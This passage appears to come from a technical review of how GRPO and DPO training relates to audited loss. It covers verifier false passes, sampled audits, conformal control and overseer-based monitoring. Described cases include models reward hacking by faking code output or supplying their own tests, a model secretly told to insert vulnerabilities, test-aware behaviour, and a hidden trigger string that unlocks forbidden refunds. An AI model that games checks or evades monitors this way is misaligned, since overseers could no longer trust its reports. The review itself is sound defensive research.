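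He et al. observed this kind of loss with Lean as the grader. They trained a theorem-proving model on 9,600 problems and tested it on 200 others. GRPO clearly improved the model's chance of finding a proof within 1 to 16 attempts, but the trained model did worse than the original at the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512. In the training samples, GRPO often raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs.

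The objective doesn't explain this pattern, because it treats all correct responses to a prompt alike and gives more weight to prompts with low success rates. He et al. suspect that the optimiser causes it. To counter it, they give a higher reward to correct proofs that are less likely under the model. During one pass over the training problems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model solved 7,707, GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with the changed reward and a second update per batch solved 8,065. On the test problems, the changed reward improved results for large numbers of attempts but slightly lowered the success rate for one or two.

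## When the reward differs from the audited loss

A guarantee about the success rate applies to the audited loss only if the reward and the audit agree. The reward often comes from a check that is easier to run than the audit, such as a few unit tests, a language model judge, or a learned reward model. Each can accept a response that the audit rejects.

### The false-pass bound

Let $R$ be a response's reward, either 0 or 1, and $\ell$ its audited loss. If the reward is 0, the loss is at most 1. If the reward is 1, the loss is whatever the audit finds. In both cases, $\ell\le(1-R)+R\,\ell$. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives

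$$L(\pi)\le\big(1-p(\pi)\big)+F(\pi),\qquad F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\ell\big]$$

where $p$ is the success rate. When the audit also gives only 0 or 1, $F$ is the share of all responses that are false passes. The audited loss is then at most the failure rate under the reward plus the false-pass rate. The bound is exact if the verifier never rejects a correct response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), a study of training on automatic checks, contains an equivalent identity.

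Both terms depend on the current policy, so training can lower the first while raising the second. Suppose a set of unit tests accepts every correct program and some incorrect ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate under the reward | 60% | 90% |
| False passes | 2% | 35% |
| Correct programs | 58% | 55% |
| Audited loss | 42% | 45% |

The success rate rises by 30 percentage points, but false passes rise by 33, so the audited loss rises by 3. A developer who kept using the 2% figure for false passes from before training would wrongly conclude that the audited loss is at most 12%.

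If no response can be a false pass, $F$ is zero for every policy and the failure rate dominates the audited loss with a constant of 1. If the model can produce even one false pass, no constant works. A policy that always gives that response to its prompt, and accepted, correct responses to all others, has a failure rate of zero but a positive audited loss.

A verifier's accuracy on old data can't rule this out, because the trained policy may often produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, even if the old policy almost never did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

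### Random errors

Some verifier errors do little lasting damage. Suppose a verifier accepts a correct response with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, whatever the response contains. The success rate is then $t(1-L)+fL$, which rearranges to

$$L=\frac{t-p}{t-f}$$

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, a success rate of 78% means an audited loss of 20%, and 6% of responses are false passes. As the success rate approaches its maximum of 90%, the audited loss and the share of responses that are false passes both approach zero. This calibration lemma requires only that $t$ and $f$ stay fixed and that $t$ exceed $f$.

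The same condition determines the direction of GRPO's updates. Rad, Filom and colleagues (*Rate or Fate?*, 2026) prove in an idealised model of training that wrong responses die out if $t>f$ and come to dominate if $t<f$. When they added artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

Slower learning still lowers scores when training time is limited. Gupta and Joshi report that in that experiment, models trained with $t-f=0.3$ scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 for models trained with error-free rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that flipping the rewards of up to 15% of groups lowered scores by at most two points, but flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

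A developer who knows how often the verifier rewards wrong answers ($f$) and correct answers ($t$) can subtract $f$ from the reward and divide by $t-f$, which makes the reward correct on average. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), this correction brought results on mathematical tests close to those with error-free rewards when $f=0.1$ and $t=0.8$. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

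Completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, by 21.4 points, even though they have $t=f$ and the theory predicts that a model should learn nothing from them. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The gains largely vanished on a newer test. One explanation is that the model had already seen the MATH-500 problems. This matters for the whole literature because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

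### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The calibration formula fails when the verifier's errors depend on the response. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained models with a variant of GRPO. When the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python code and invent the code's output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the clean checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, the model added it to mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

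In another run, the checker accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so most groups had identical rewards and training stalled. Egashira and colleagues also found that accuracy could collapse when the checker's errors were on only one side of the right answer, but only leveled off when they were on both sides. The one-sided checker therefore produced the worse model despite its lower error rate.

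Moya and colleagues analyse when false passes displace correct responses. The simplest case has one correct response, one false pass and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. Gradient ascent on the success rate favours whichever accepted response is already more probable, so a false pass at 2% would become less probable relative to a correct response at 58%.

Responses share parameters in a neural network, so an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour false passes even more. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on the initial share of false passes among accepted responses. Correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then declined at 30%, and declined throughout at 50%.

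They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with GRPO to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. Before GRPO, the model had learned from a mixture of correct responses, wrong responses that the verifier accepted, and responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so the audited loss was 97.8%.

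A developer can't tell from the training log alone whether the reward differs from the audited loss. Two tasks can have the same prompts and verifier, even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the responses, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to the training log can distinguish the two tasks, and that no method restricted to it can guarantee fewer false passes without also reducing correct responses. Information about correctness has to come from elsewhere, such as a person who reads the responses.

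### Auditing a sample of accepted answers

A stronger check is often available but takes too many resources to run on every response. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) apply one to a sample of the responses that the weaker verifier accepts during GRPO training. The developer has to choose which accepted responses to check and what reward to give those that fail.

Let $a$ be the reward for an accepted response and $b$ the reward for an ordinary failure. Suppose the audit checks false pass $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and changes its reward from $a$ to $c_i$ if it catches it. Their Lemma 1 shows that, when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the average update depends on the audit only through

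$$\pi_i\,(c_i-a)$$

This follows because advantages are then linear in the rewards. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, checking every accepted response and giving false passes a reward of 0 lowers their average reward by 1. Checking half of the accepted responses and giving the false passes caught a reward of −1 has the same average effect. Checking whole groups instead of single responses doesn't change the average update either, as long as each response is equally likely to be checked.

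The lemma doesn't determine which groups to check first, so Li and colleagues calculate how strongly GRPO reinforces a false pass. In a group of 16 responses, a false pass has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only accepted response, 0.97 if eight are accepted and 0.25 if fifteen are. Checks therefore have the most effect in groups with few accepted responses. Their Theorem 1 proves that auditing these groups first minimises the total advantage of false passes in a single step. The theorem compares only methods that audit whole groups, choose them by the number of accepted responses and use a fixed penalty. It also assumes that a check's value does not increase with the number of accepted responses.

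The reward for a caught false pass also matters. In a group of four with rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, where the accepted response is a false pass, changing its reward to 0 makes all the advantages zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Changing it to −1 turns its advantage from 1.73 to −1.73. In general, if the accepted response has reward $a$ and the others have reward $b$, changing its reward to $2b-a$ exactly reverses all the advantages.

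Li and colleagues tested this on LeetCode programming problems, where a model could pass the quick check by supplying its own test function. At the start, about a quarter of the responses passed falsely. The researchers audited about a third of the accepted responses and used the reversing penalty. The table covers the last ten of 40 training steps, with ranges over three runs where available.

| Audit method | False passes | Correct responses |
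|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 37.0% |
| Single responses at random | 45.6–55.8% | 29.1–40.4% |
| Whole groups at random | 36.3–51.7% | 32.6–43.4% |
| Groups with fewest accepted responses first | 0–0.2% | 34.2–41.8% |

The last method also needed about half as many checks as either random method, because it had fewer accepted responses to check once false passes had disappeared.

The targeted audits made the success rate an accurate measure again, but the share of correct responses to programming problems hardly changed, so the audited loss didn't measurably improve. In one run with random groups, the cheap verifier accepted 79.7% of responses, although only 43.4% were correct. In the corresponding run with the new method, it accepted 41.9%, and 41.8% were correct.

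Correctness improved on Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles in which a model can cheat by changing the target number. Auditing first the groups with few accepted responses reduced false passes to 0.1%, compared with 50.1% with random auditing, and raised accuracy on held-out problems by 5.3 points. This comparison included only one run of random auditing.

The method can fail if the audit is too small or the penalty too weak. On LeetCode, checking 20% of accepted responses was enough, but checking 10% left 40% to 45% false passes. Even when the strong check covered every accepted response, treating false passes as ordinary failures left 1.4% to 21.1% of them in three runs. The reversing penalty eliminated them.

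The sign of the total advantage of false passes at the start correctly predicted whether they would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs. But the average update doesn't fully determine the outcome. On Countdown-Code, two methods whose average update matches that of a full audit ended 6 to 12 points below the targeted method in held-out accuracy, while a full audit stayed within about two points of it. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to random variation in the updates and to how the audits were allocated.

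Moya and colleagues had reported better results for a different correction, which uses audited responses to adjust the gradient. On the digit task, it reached 95.2% correctness with a quarter of accepted responses audited. On Countdown-Code, the original version made the policy collapse within one step. With an adapted version, false passes rose to 64.8%, but that result doesn't test the method as designed. The targeted method has been tested only on models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and all its experiments assumed that the strong check was always right.

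### Reward scale and judge errors in PROBE

*PROBE*, also from October 2026, compares how DPO, GRPO and GFlowNet learn from an imperfect reward. Each method trains a model to play a customer of a flight-booking agent and rewards it for making the agent break its rules. All three use the same procedure to generate and score conversations. GFlowNet aims to produce each conversation with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so that it keeps finding different kinds of violation.

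The objectives respond differently to changes in the reward scale. Suppose four candidates have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Change to the rewards | DPO's preferred and rejected candidates | GRPO's advantage for the second-best | GFlowNet's ratio of best to second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fourth, first | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| Add 5 to each | Fourth, first | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| Double each | Fourth, first | 0.45 | 7.4 |
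| Square each | Fourth, first | 0.14 | 148 |

Rescaling the rewards affects GFlowNet but not GRPO or DPO. Squaring them also affects GRPO because it changes their relative gaps, but DPO's training pair stays the same because the order of the rewards doesn't change.

A reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere therefore does no harm with any of the three. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about selecting the best of several outputs. The damage comes from errors that favour some responses over others.

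The judge in *PROBE*, a language model that helped score four of the agent's 20 rules during training, made many such errors. When two people labelled a sample of its verdicts, they agreed with only 38 of the 159 violations it had flagged. One of the four rules required the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking. Under GRPO, flagged violations of this rule rose from 133 to 302 during training, although the agent hardly ever changed a booking and an exact check of its actions confirmed none of the violations.

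DPO showed no such rise, possibly because it ignores the size of rewards, but a comparison with one trained model per method can't establish the cause. The false violations had little effect on the main result. When exact checks replaced the judge, the best models' coverage fell from 12 of the 20 rules to 11.

### Learned reward models

A learned reward model scores responses on a scale, so its errors are not limited to false passes. As the policy moves away from the reference policy, the true reward often rises at first and then falls while the learned reward keeps rising. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this finding to experiments by Gao and colleagues, and *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes the same pattern in image generators.

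The decline can begin very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model for legal reasoning on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, but accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Of 320 questions the model answered both before and after training, 141 went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

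A KL penalty or early stopping limits the damage from exploiting errors in the reward, but neither can separate that exploitation from real progress. A reward model that does better on fixed test data may not help either. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation data than those that don't, but often did worse when used to supply the reward for training.

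### How far exact checkers close the gap

Developers can argue that exact checkers in mathematics and programming rarely give false passes, and the evidence partly supports them. Gupta and Joshi cite rule-based checkers for mathematics whose accepted answers are correct at least 99% of the time. These checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unfamiliar format. Such rejections slow training and loosen the false-pass bound, but the bound still holds.

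Tests that pass some wrong programs can still be harmless in training. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that stricter tests rejected, though only about half of such programs were wrong. Training on the original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2 points, and false passes didn't increase over 800 steps.

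Even an exact checker can miss errors outside the property it checks. The proof checker Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. An audit of five formal-proof benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements with no real content and statements that could not be proved. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. In a set of logic puzzles, the checker tested only whether each example received the right label. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding the rule.

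False passes may also be most common on the problems where a model most needs checking. After training with randomly chosen audits on LeetCode, Li and colleagues' models supplied their own tests in over 90% of responses to both easy and hard held-out problems. False passes made up 31.8% of responses on the hardest third of problems but 1.9% on the easiest third, because the programs for easy problems were usually correct anyway.

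The size of the gap also depends on what the audit measures. If it measures only whether the final answer to a math problem is right, a good rule-based checker produces few false passes. If the audit also requires valid reasoning, every right answer reached through faulty steps is a false pass, and the same checker may no longer give a useful bound.

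## How practitioners handle the gap

Teams that publish their training recipes use the DPO loss and the GRPO reward to check that training is running properly, but they choose among the resulting models by testing them. Theorists who lack a lemma connecting the surrogate objective to the true loss either admit the limitation or assume the lemma. A developer can also ignore the training objective and audit the finished model's responses.

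### Choosing DPO settings and checkpoints

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the most detailed public accounts. It covers a family of open models trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a variant of GRPO. In the DPO stage, the team trained models with different learning rates and numbers of preference pairs, making one pass over the data each time. They chose among these models without using the DPO loss, first shortlisting them by their scores on a suite of benchmarks and then putting informal questions to each one, which they call "vibe tests".

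The team varied the number of preference pairs because too much DPO makes a model worse. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell. Scores on a mathematics competition were still rising at that point, so no single stopping point was best for all three.

A developer who chooses by average score can also miss a decline in the quantity that matters most to them. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model at each of its three stages.

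| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

If the safety score is the percentage of safe responses, the audited loss rose from 0.079 to 0.111 during DPO, while most other scores improved.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested whether the DPO loss on held-out pairs could replace such evaluations. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and scored the trained models on eleven benchmarks. Choosing the combination with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others, where 0 means choosing the best combination and 1 the worst. The rank correlations between low loss and good scores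 were only 0.18 and 0.10. For the smallest model, the combination with the lowest loss was the worst one for chat.

The loss depends on $\beta$, which explains part of this. But when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same $\beta$, the correlation between loss and overall benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. They trained each combination only once, so the individual correlations are noisy.

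At 4 billion parameters, the best combination of settings would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst, and the worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO. Settings also didn't transfer reliably between preference datasets. For the two largest models, the best of nine combinations on one dataset was the worst on another. One way to compare settings with less compute was to evaluate each model after about 30% of training, when the ranking had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final one.

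Published values of $\beta$ differ less than they appear to, because some versions of DPO add up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens and others average them. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values from 0.01 to 0.3 for ordinary DPO, which uses the total. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open models, settled on 5 for a version that uses the average, which was the only one of the three methods the Tulu team tried that improved on their starting model overall. For a response of 500 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 on the average equals a $\beta$ of 0.01 on the total. A $\beta$ of 0.01 also gave the best overall scores when Mahadik and colleagues trained on Olmo's preference data, though it was the lowest value they tried.

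In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), researchers chose a DPO model by its validation loss. They kept the model from the end of the first pass over the data, which had the lowest loss, although the model from halfway through that pass earned a slightly higher reward for its responses. They suspected that imperfect optimisation caused the mismatch, since a policy and its implicit reward are equivalent only at the exact optimum.

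The DPO margin is also a poor guide on its own. Lambert shows a training run of a small Olmo model in which the margin widened while the log-probability of the preferred responses drifted down. Teams that track this log-probability separately can detect the decline, known as likelihood displacement, during training.

### Monitoring GRPO

During reinforcement learning, the *Olmo 3* team tracked the reward for each type of task and the average length of responses. The reward rose steadily for every type, but a higher training reward didn't mean a better model. A model trained on a mixture of tasks earned less reward on each type than a model trained on that type alone, but it did as well or better on benchmarks. When the team trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, scores rose on IFEval, which tests such instructions, but fell on AlpacaEval.

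The logged reward didn't estimate the success rate on typical prompts. Before training the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team removed prompts that the starting model solved more than 62.5% of the time. During training, they discarded groups in which all rewards were equal. They also omitted the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation.

To choose the final Instruct model, the team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO models, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better on vibe tests. They then ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score, response length and vibe tests. The team first released the largest reasoning model after 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 and stopped for lack of computing power. Between the two releases, its score on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its scores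 were still improving when training stopped, so a theorem about the exact optimum doesn't describe it.

Other teams also watch entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a paper on the search function of the assistant Yuanbao, reports entropy and a judge's score on held-out queries. Over 108 steps of GRPO, the score rose from 8.54 to 9.60 out of 10, and entropy rose from 0.62 to 0.75.

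Even when a team measures success directly, the model that scores best before GRPO may not be the best one to train further. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares versions of a Qwen model with different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. The version that most often succeeded on its first attempt before GRPO performed worst after it. That version had already concentrated its probability on a few responses, which left GRPO less to reinforce. Starting from a less heavily fine-tuned version raised the chance of success within ten attempts by 9 percentage points.

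### Assuming the missing lemma

Theorists often prove a result for the true loss and then train a surrogate, as Kallus does with an explicit warning. An alternative is to include the missing link between the surrogate and the true loss as an assumption in the theorem. Overman and Bayati (2026) do this in an appendix to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, where they call the assumption "surrogate dominance".

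Their method controls a model after training. In each situation $s$, a strong model proposes several actions and gives each a utility $U$. One action is a safe default, such as passing the customer to a human. Weaker models, called overseers, score every action. The penalty $\Delta(s,a)$ adds up how far each overseer's score for action $a$ is from its score for the default. The system takes the action with the highest value of $U-\lambda\Delta$, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. If $\ell$ is the loss from an action, surrogate dominance means that for some $c>0$ and every action,

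$$\Delta(s,a)\ge c\,\ell(s,a)$$

Dividing by $c$ gives $\ell\le\Delta/c$, a domination lemma with the constant $1/c$. The sentence introducing the assumption says the penalty must "lower bound the loss", which is backwards. If the penalty were only a lower bound, a harmful action could have zero penalty, and no amount of caution would exclude it. The formula and the proof correctly treat $\Delta/c$ as an upper bound on the loss.

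Suppose no action's utility exceeds the default's by more than $B$. An action with a loss of at least $\varepsilon$ has a penalty of at least $c\varepsilon$, so if $\lambda\ge B/(c\varepsilon)$, the penalty cancels any advantage it has over the default. Ties go to the default, so the system never takes such an action. With $B=1$, $c=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a $\lambda$ of 5 is enough.

The assumption takes the place of a proof about the overseers. In the coding experiment by Overman and Bayati, each overseer saw a proposed change and four random files, and the deliberate vulnerabilities resembled ordinary programming choices. If every overseer gives a vulnerable change the same score as the default, the change has a penalty of zero but a loss of 1, so no positive $c$ works. To verify $c$, a developer would need to know the loss of every action the model might propose. The paper's main theorem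 avoids this assumption by using losses observed during deployment.

### Auditing the finished model

A developer can do without any link between the surrogate and the loss by drawing random prompts from those the model will receive, having the model answer them, and grading the answers with a trusted check. Let $\hat L$ be the average loss on $n$ independent responses. Because each loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that

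$$L(\pi)\le\hat L+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 responses and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.039. If the refund agent breaks a rule in 4% of the sample, its audited loss is at most 7.9%. The bound holds whether the developer used DPO, GRPO or neither, and it requires no assumptions about annotators, coverage or the network.

The inequality applies to a model chosen before the audit. If the developer audits 20 checkpoints and keeps the best, its low score may be partly luck. For all 20 bounds to hold together with probability at least 0.95, each may fail with probability at most 0.05/20. This replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(20/\delta)$ and raises the term to 0.055. Auditing the chosen checkpoint again on new responses brings the term back to 0.039.

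Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when faults are rare. For 40 faults in 1,000 responses, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 5.2% instead of 7.9%. If a sample of $n$ responses contains no faults, the upper bound is about $3/n$, because a model with a fault rate of $p$ produces $n$ clean responses in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. For 1,000 clean responses, the bound is about 0.3%.

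| Fault rate to establish | Clean responses needed, exact calculation | Clean responses needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |

If a person needs one minute per response, checking 3 million responses takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Finding a single fault would raise the number of responses required to about 4.7 million. The model must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true fault rate of one in a million, it would get through 3 million responses without a fault only 5% of the time, compared with 74% at a rate of one in ten million.

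### What invalidates an audit

Reusing the same prompts and responses weakens the bound, especially when earlier results influence later training. Suppose a developer audits a model on 1,000 prompts, learns only whether it passed, adjusts training, and repeats this 20 times with the same prompts. Each result leads to one of two next models, so the process could have produced about a million different models. A bound that covers them all adds 9.2 percentage points to the measured rate. After 1,000 rounds, it would add 59 points.

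Training on the audit's prompts or verdicts does more damage, because the model can learn the right responses to those prompts alone. The *Olmo 3* team removed training examples that shared at least half of a benchmark question's eight-word sequences, though a paraphrase could get past this filter. Their reinforcement learning also used types of constraint taken from IFEval, which makes IFEval a poor audit of instruction following. IFBench is a better one because its constraints were not used in training. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score by 12.3 points and the IFBench score by 13.3, so the improvement wasn't confined to familiar constraints. The audits that Li and colleagues run during GRPO change the reward, so a developer who uses them still needs a separate final audit.

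The prompts may also change after the audit. If 5% of real prompts are of a kind that the audit didn't include, a model with an audited loss of 1% could have a loss of almost 6% in use. Users looking for weaknesses deliberately send such prompts. The loss in use can also be higher than the audited loss if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, even if the wording of real prompts otherwise matches the audit.

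The audit must examine the responses that users receive. A developer may sample 64 responses and deliver the one that a reward model scores highest. If the reward model greatly overrates one response in a thousand, up to 6% of the delivered responses could be overrated. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a general version of this for searches in chemistry and machine learning that use a model to predict the best candidates. They recommend repeating the whole selection process many times and checking only the winners. In their experiments on three design tasks, such audits predicted the quality of later selections much more reliably than the model's average accuracy did. They consider an audit's result invalid once the model is retrained or the candidates change.

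The judge used in an audit can make mistakes too. If it misses half of all faults at random, the true rate may be twice the measured bound. A larger sample won't reveal a kind of fault that the judge never recognises. Using two judges helps only if their errors differ. Mahadik and colleagues found that their two language-model judges ranked the larger Qwen3 models' settings almost identically, but they point out that both judges could share a bias. False alarms are also a problem when faults are very rare. A judge that wrongly flags one good response in 10,000 produces about 300 false alarms in an audit of 3 million responses, and someone has to examine each one.

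### The sealed audit

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (June 2026) propose using a fixed, hidden audit to measure an agent's progress during training. After each step, the agent earns a reward equal to the fall in its audit loss. If the loss goes from 0.30 to 0.20 and then to 0.25, the rewards are 0.10 and −0.05. The intermediate values cancel, so the rewards sum to the overall improvement of 0.05, and the agent can't collect reward indefinitely without getting better.

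This requires negative rewards when the loss rises. If the developer replaced them with zero, the agent could alternate between losses of 0.20 and 0.25 and earn 0.05 each time it recovered. The loss must also come from the same audit throughout, because an agent scored on data it selects itself can improve on that data while getting worse on the audit.

A real audit has a finite number of examples. Let $\Delta_n$ be the largest difference between the measured and the true loss for any model that training might reach. Their Theorem 2 states that the total measured reward exceeds the true improvement by at most $2\Delta_n$, however long training lasts, because only the first and last measurements matter. For losses between 0 and 1 and a list of $N$ models fixed in advance,

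$$\Delta_n\le\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 20 models and 1,000 examples, $\Delta_n$ is at most 0.058, so the measured improvement can overstate the true one by up to 11.6 percentage points. If every possible setting of a network's billion 16-bit parameters counts as a model, bringing $\Delta_n$ down to 0.1 would take about 550 billion examples. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the guarantee becomes vacuous for models that can memorise the audit.

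The experiments used small networks on artificial puzzles with coloured grids. In one, an attacker could submit 8,000 candidate models to an audit of 200 examples and see each score. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs, and the final measured improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24 on average, well above the limit of 1.64. The loss is logarithmic and can reach about 4.6. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the formula gives a limit of 1.64 for 8,000 models fixed in advance. The attacker chose each candidate in response to earlier scores, so the set of models it could have submitted was far larger.

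Scoring each submission on a fresh part of the audit reduced the excess to 1.37, just below the limit. Three other methods reduced it to zero: rounding the scores, releasing only one score at the end, and using the Ladder mechanism, which reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. The attack also failed against audits of 3,200 or more examples. In a separate test, training directly on an audit of 24 examples gave a measured improvement of 2.39 but raised the true loss by 1.50.

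These defences make it harder for model developers to choose between similar checkpoints, because the scores reveal less. Mittal and Gupta didn't test the method on language models or with DPO or GRPO. The accounting would work for any bounded audited loss, but the experiments don't show how well a language model could learn to exploit the scores.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use audited examples to set a rule for when to trust a model's output. Suppose the refund agent sends a response only if a confidence score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the customer to a human. The developer wants the agent to send faulty responses to at most 5% of requests. With 1,000 audited examples, conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold at which the agent would have sent at most 49 faulty responses. The limit is 49 because the method adds one to the number of faults and requires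 the total to be at most 5% of 1,001. If the next request resembles the audited ones, the chance of sending a faulty response is then at most 5%, averaged over possible audits.

The score can be any surrogate, including a reward model or DPO's implicit reward, and it doesn't need a proven relationship to the loss. The guarantee still holds if the score is poor, but the agent becomes less useful. For example, if 20% of the agent's responses are faulty and the score carries no information about which ones, the agent can send only about a quarter of its responses.

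Most published applications filter or select a trained model's outputs. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes methods that split a response into claims and remove the doubtful ones. Some of these methods then use a language model to repair the text, which can introduce new false claims. The paper's own method instead makes reliable responses more likely during sampling. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) targets rare but severe outcomes, such as highly toxic responses. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites a method designed for models trained with verifiable rewards, the usual setting for GRPO. Liu and colleagues use conformal calibration within DPO training, but their guarantee concerns preferences, not the audited loss.

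The main theorem of Overman and Bayati extends the idea to a stream of actions. After each action, the system observes the loss $\ell_t$ and adjusts its caution:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

With a target $\alpha$ of 5% and a step size $\eta$ of 0.3, each failure raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to offset one failure, a failure rate of 5%. The long-run rate can't exceed the target even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the default is harmless and every other action has a positive penalty.

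Overman and Bayati tested an oversight system on 300 software problems, using a coding model secretly instructed to insert a vulnerability in about half of its most thorough solutions. The system accepted a vulnerable change in 5.0% of cases when the target was 5%, and in 9.7% when the target was 10%. At the 5% target, it solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it always took the default and 29.0% without oversight, so most of the safety came from giving up the better solutions. The system also needs feedback on the true loss after each action. Overman and Bayati note that controlling a long-run rate isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

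### Whether measuring afterwards is enough

For common faults, a developer who can audit the trained model has little reason to rely on a theoretical bound. An audit of 1,000 responses bounds the loss to within four percentage points of the measured rate, while the coverage guarantee of Huang and colleagues would require quadrillions of preference pairs for a billion-parameter model.

Rare and hidden faults are the best argument for wanting a guarantee from training. At a fault rate of one in a million, a service that gives 100 million responses a day would produce 100 faults daily. A model might also grant a forbidden refund only when a message contains a particular twelve-character string. Random prompts would almost never contain that string, but someone who knew it could get the refund every time. A proof that training can't produce such behaviour would protect the developer without anyone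 having to find the string.

The lemmas for DPO and GRPO don't prove that the true loss will fall. They bound averages, and behaviour that never appears in the training data or the sampled responses doesn't affect the measured surrogate. GRPO's domination bound has the same sampling problem as an audit, because a developer who wants to show that the failure rate is below one in a million must estimate the success rate that precisely. Theory can still help developers decide where to look for failures, for example in responses that the preference data don't cover.

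Targeted audits can verify lower fault rates if the developer knows which prompts are dangerous. Suppose one request in a thousand asks for a forbidden refund. Three thousand clean responses to such requests bound the fault rate among them at 0.1%, and hence at one in a million overall. This assumes that the agent never grants a forbidden refund on any other request. The developer could avoid that assumption by making the payment software reject forbidden refunds, but most faults, such as bad advice or a wrong explanation, have no such mechanical check.
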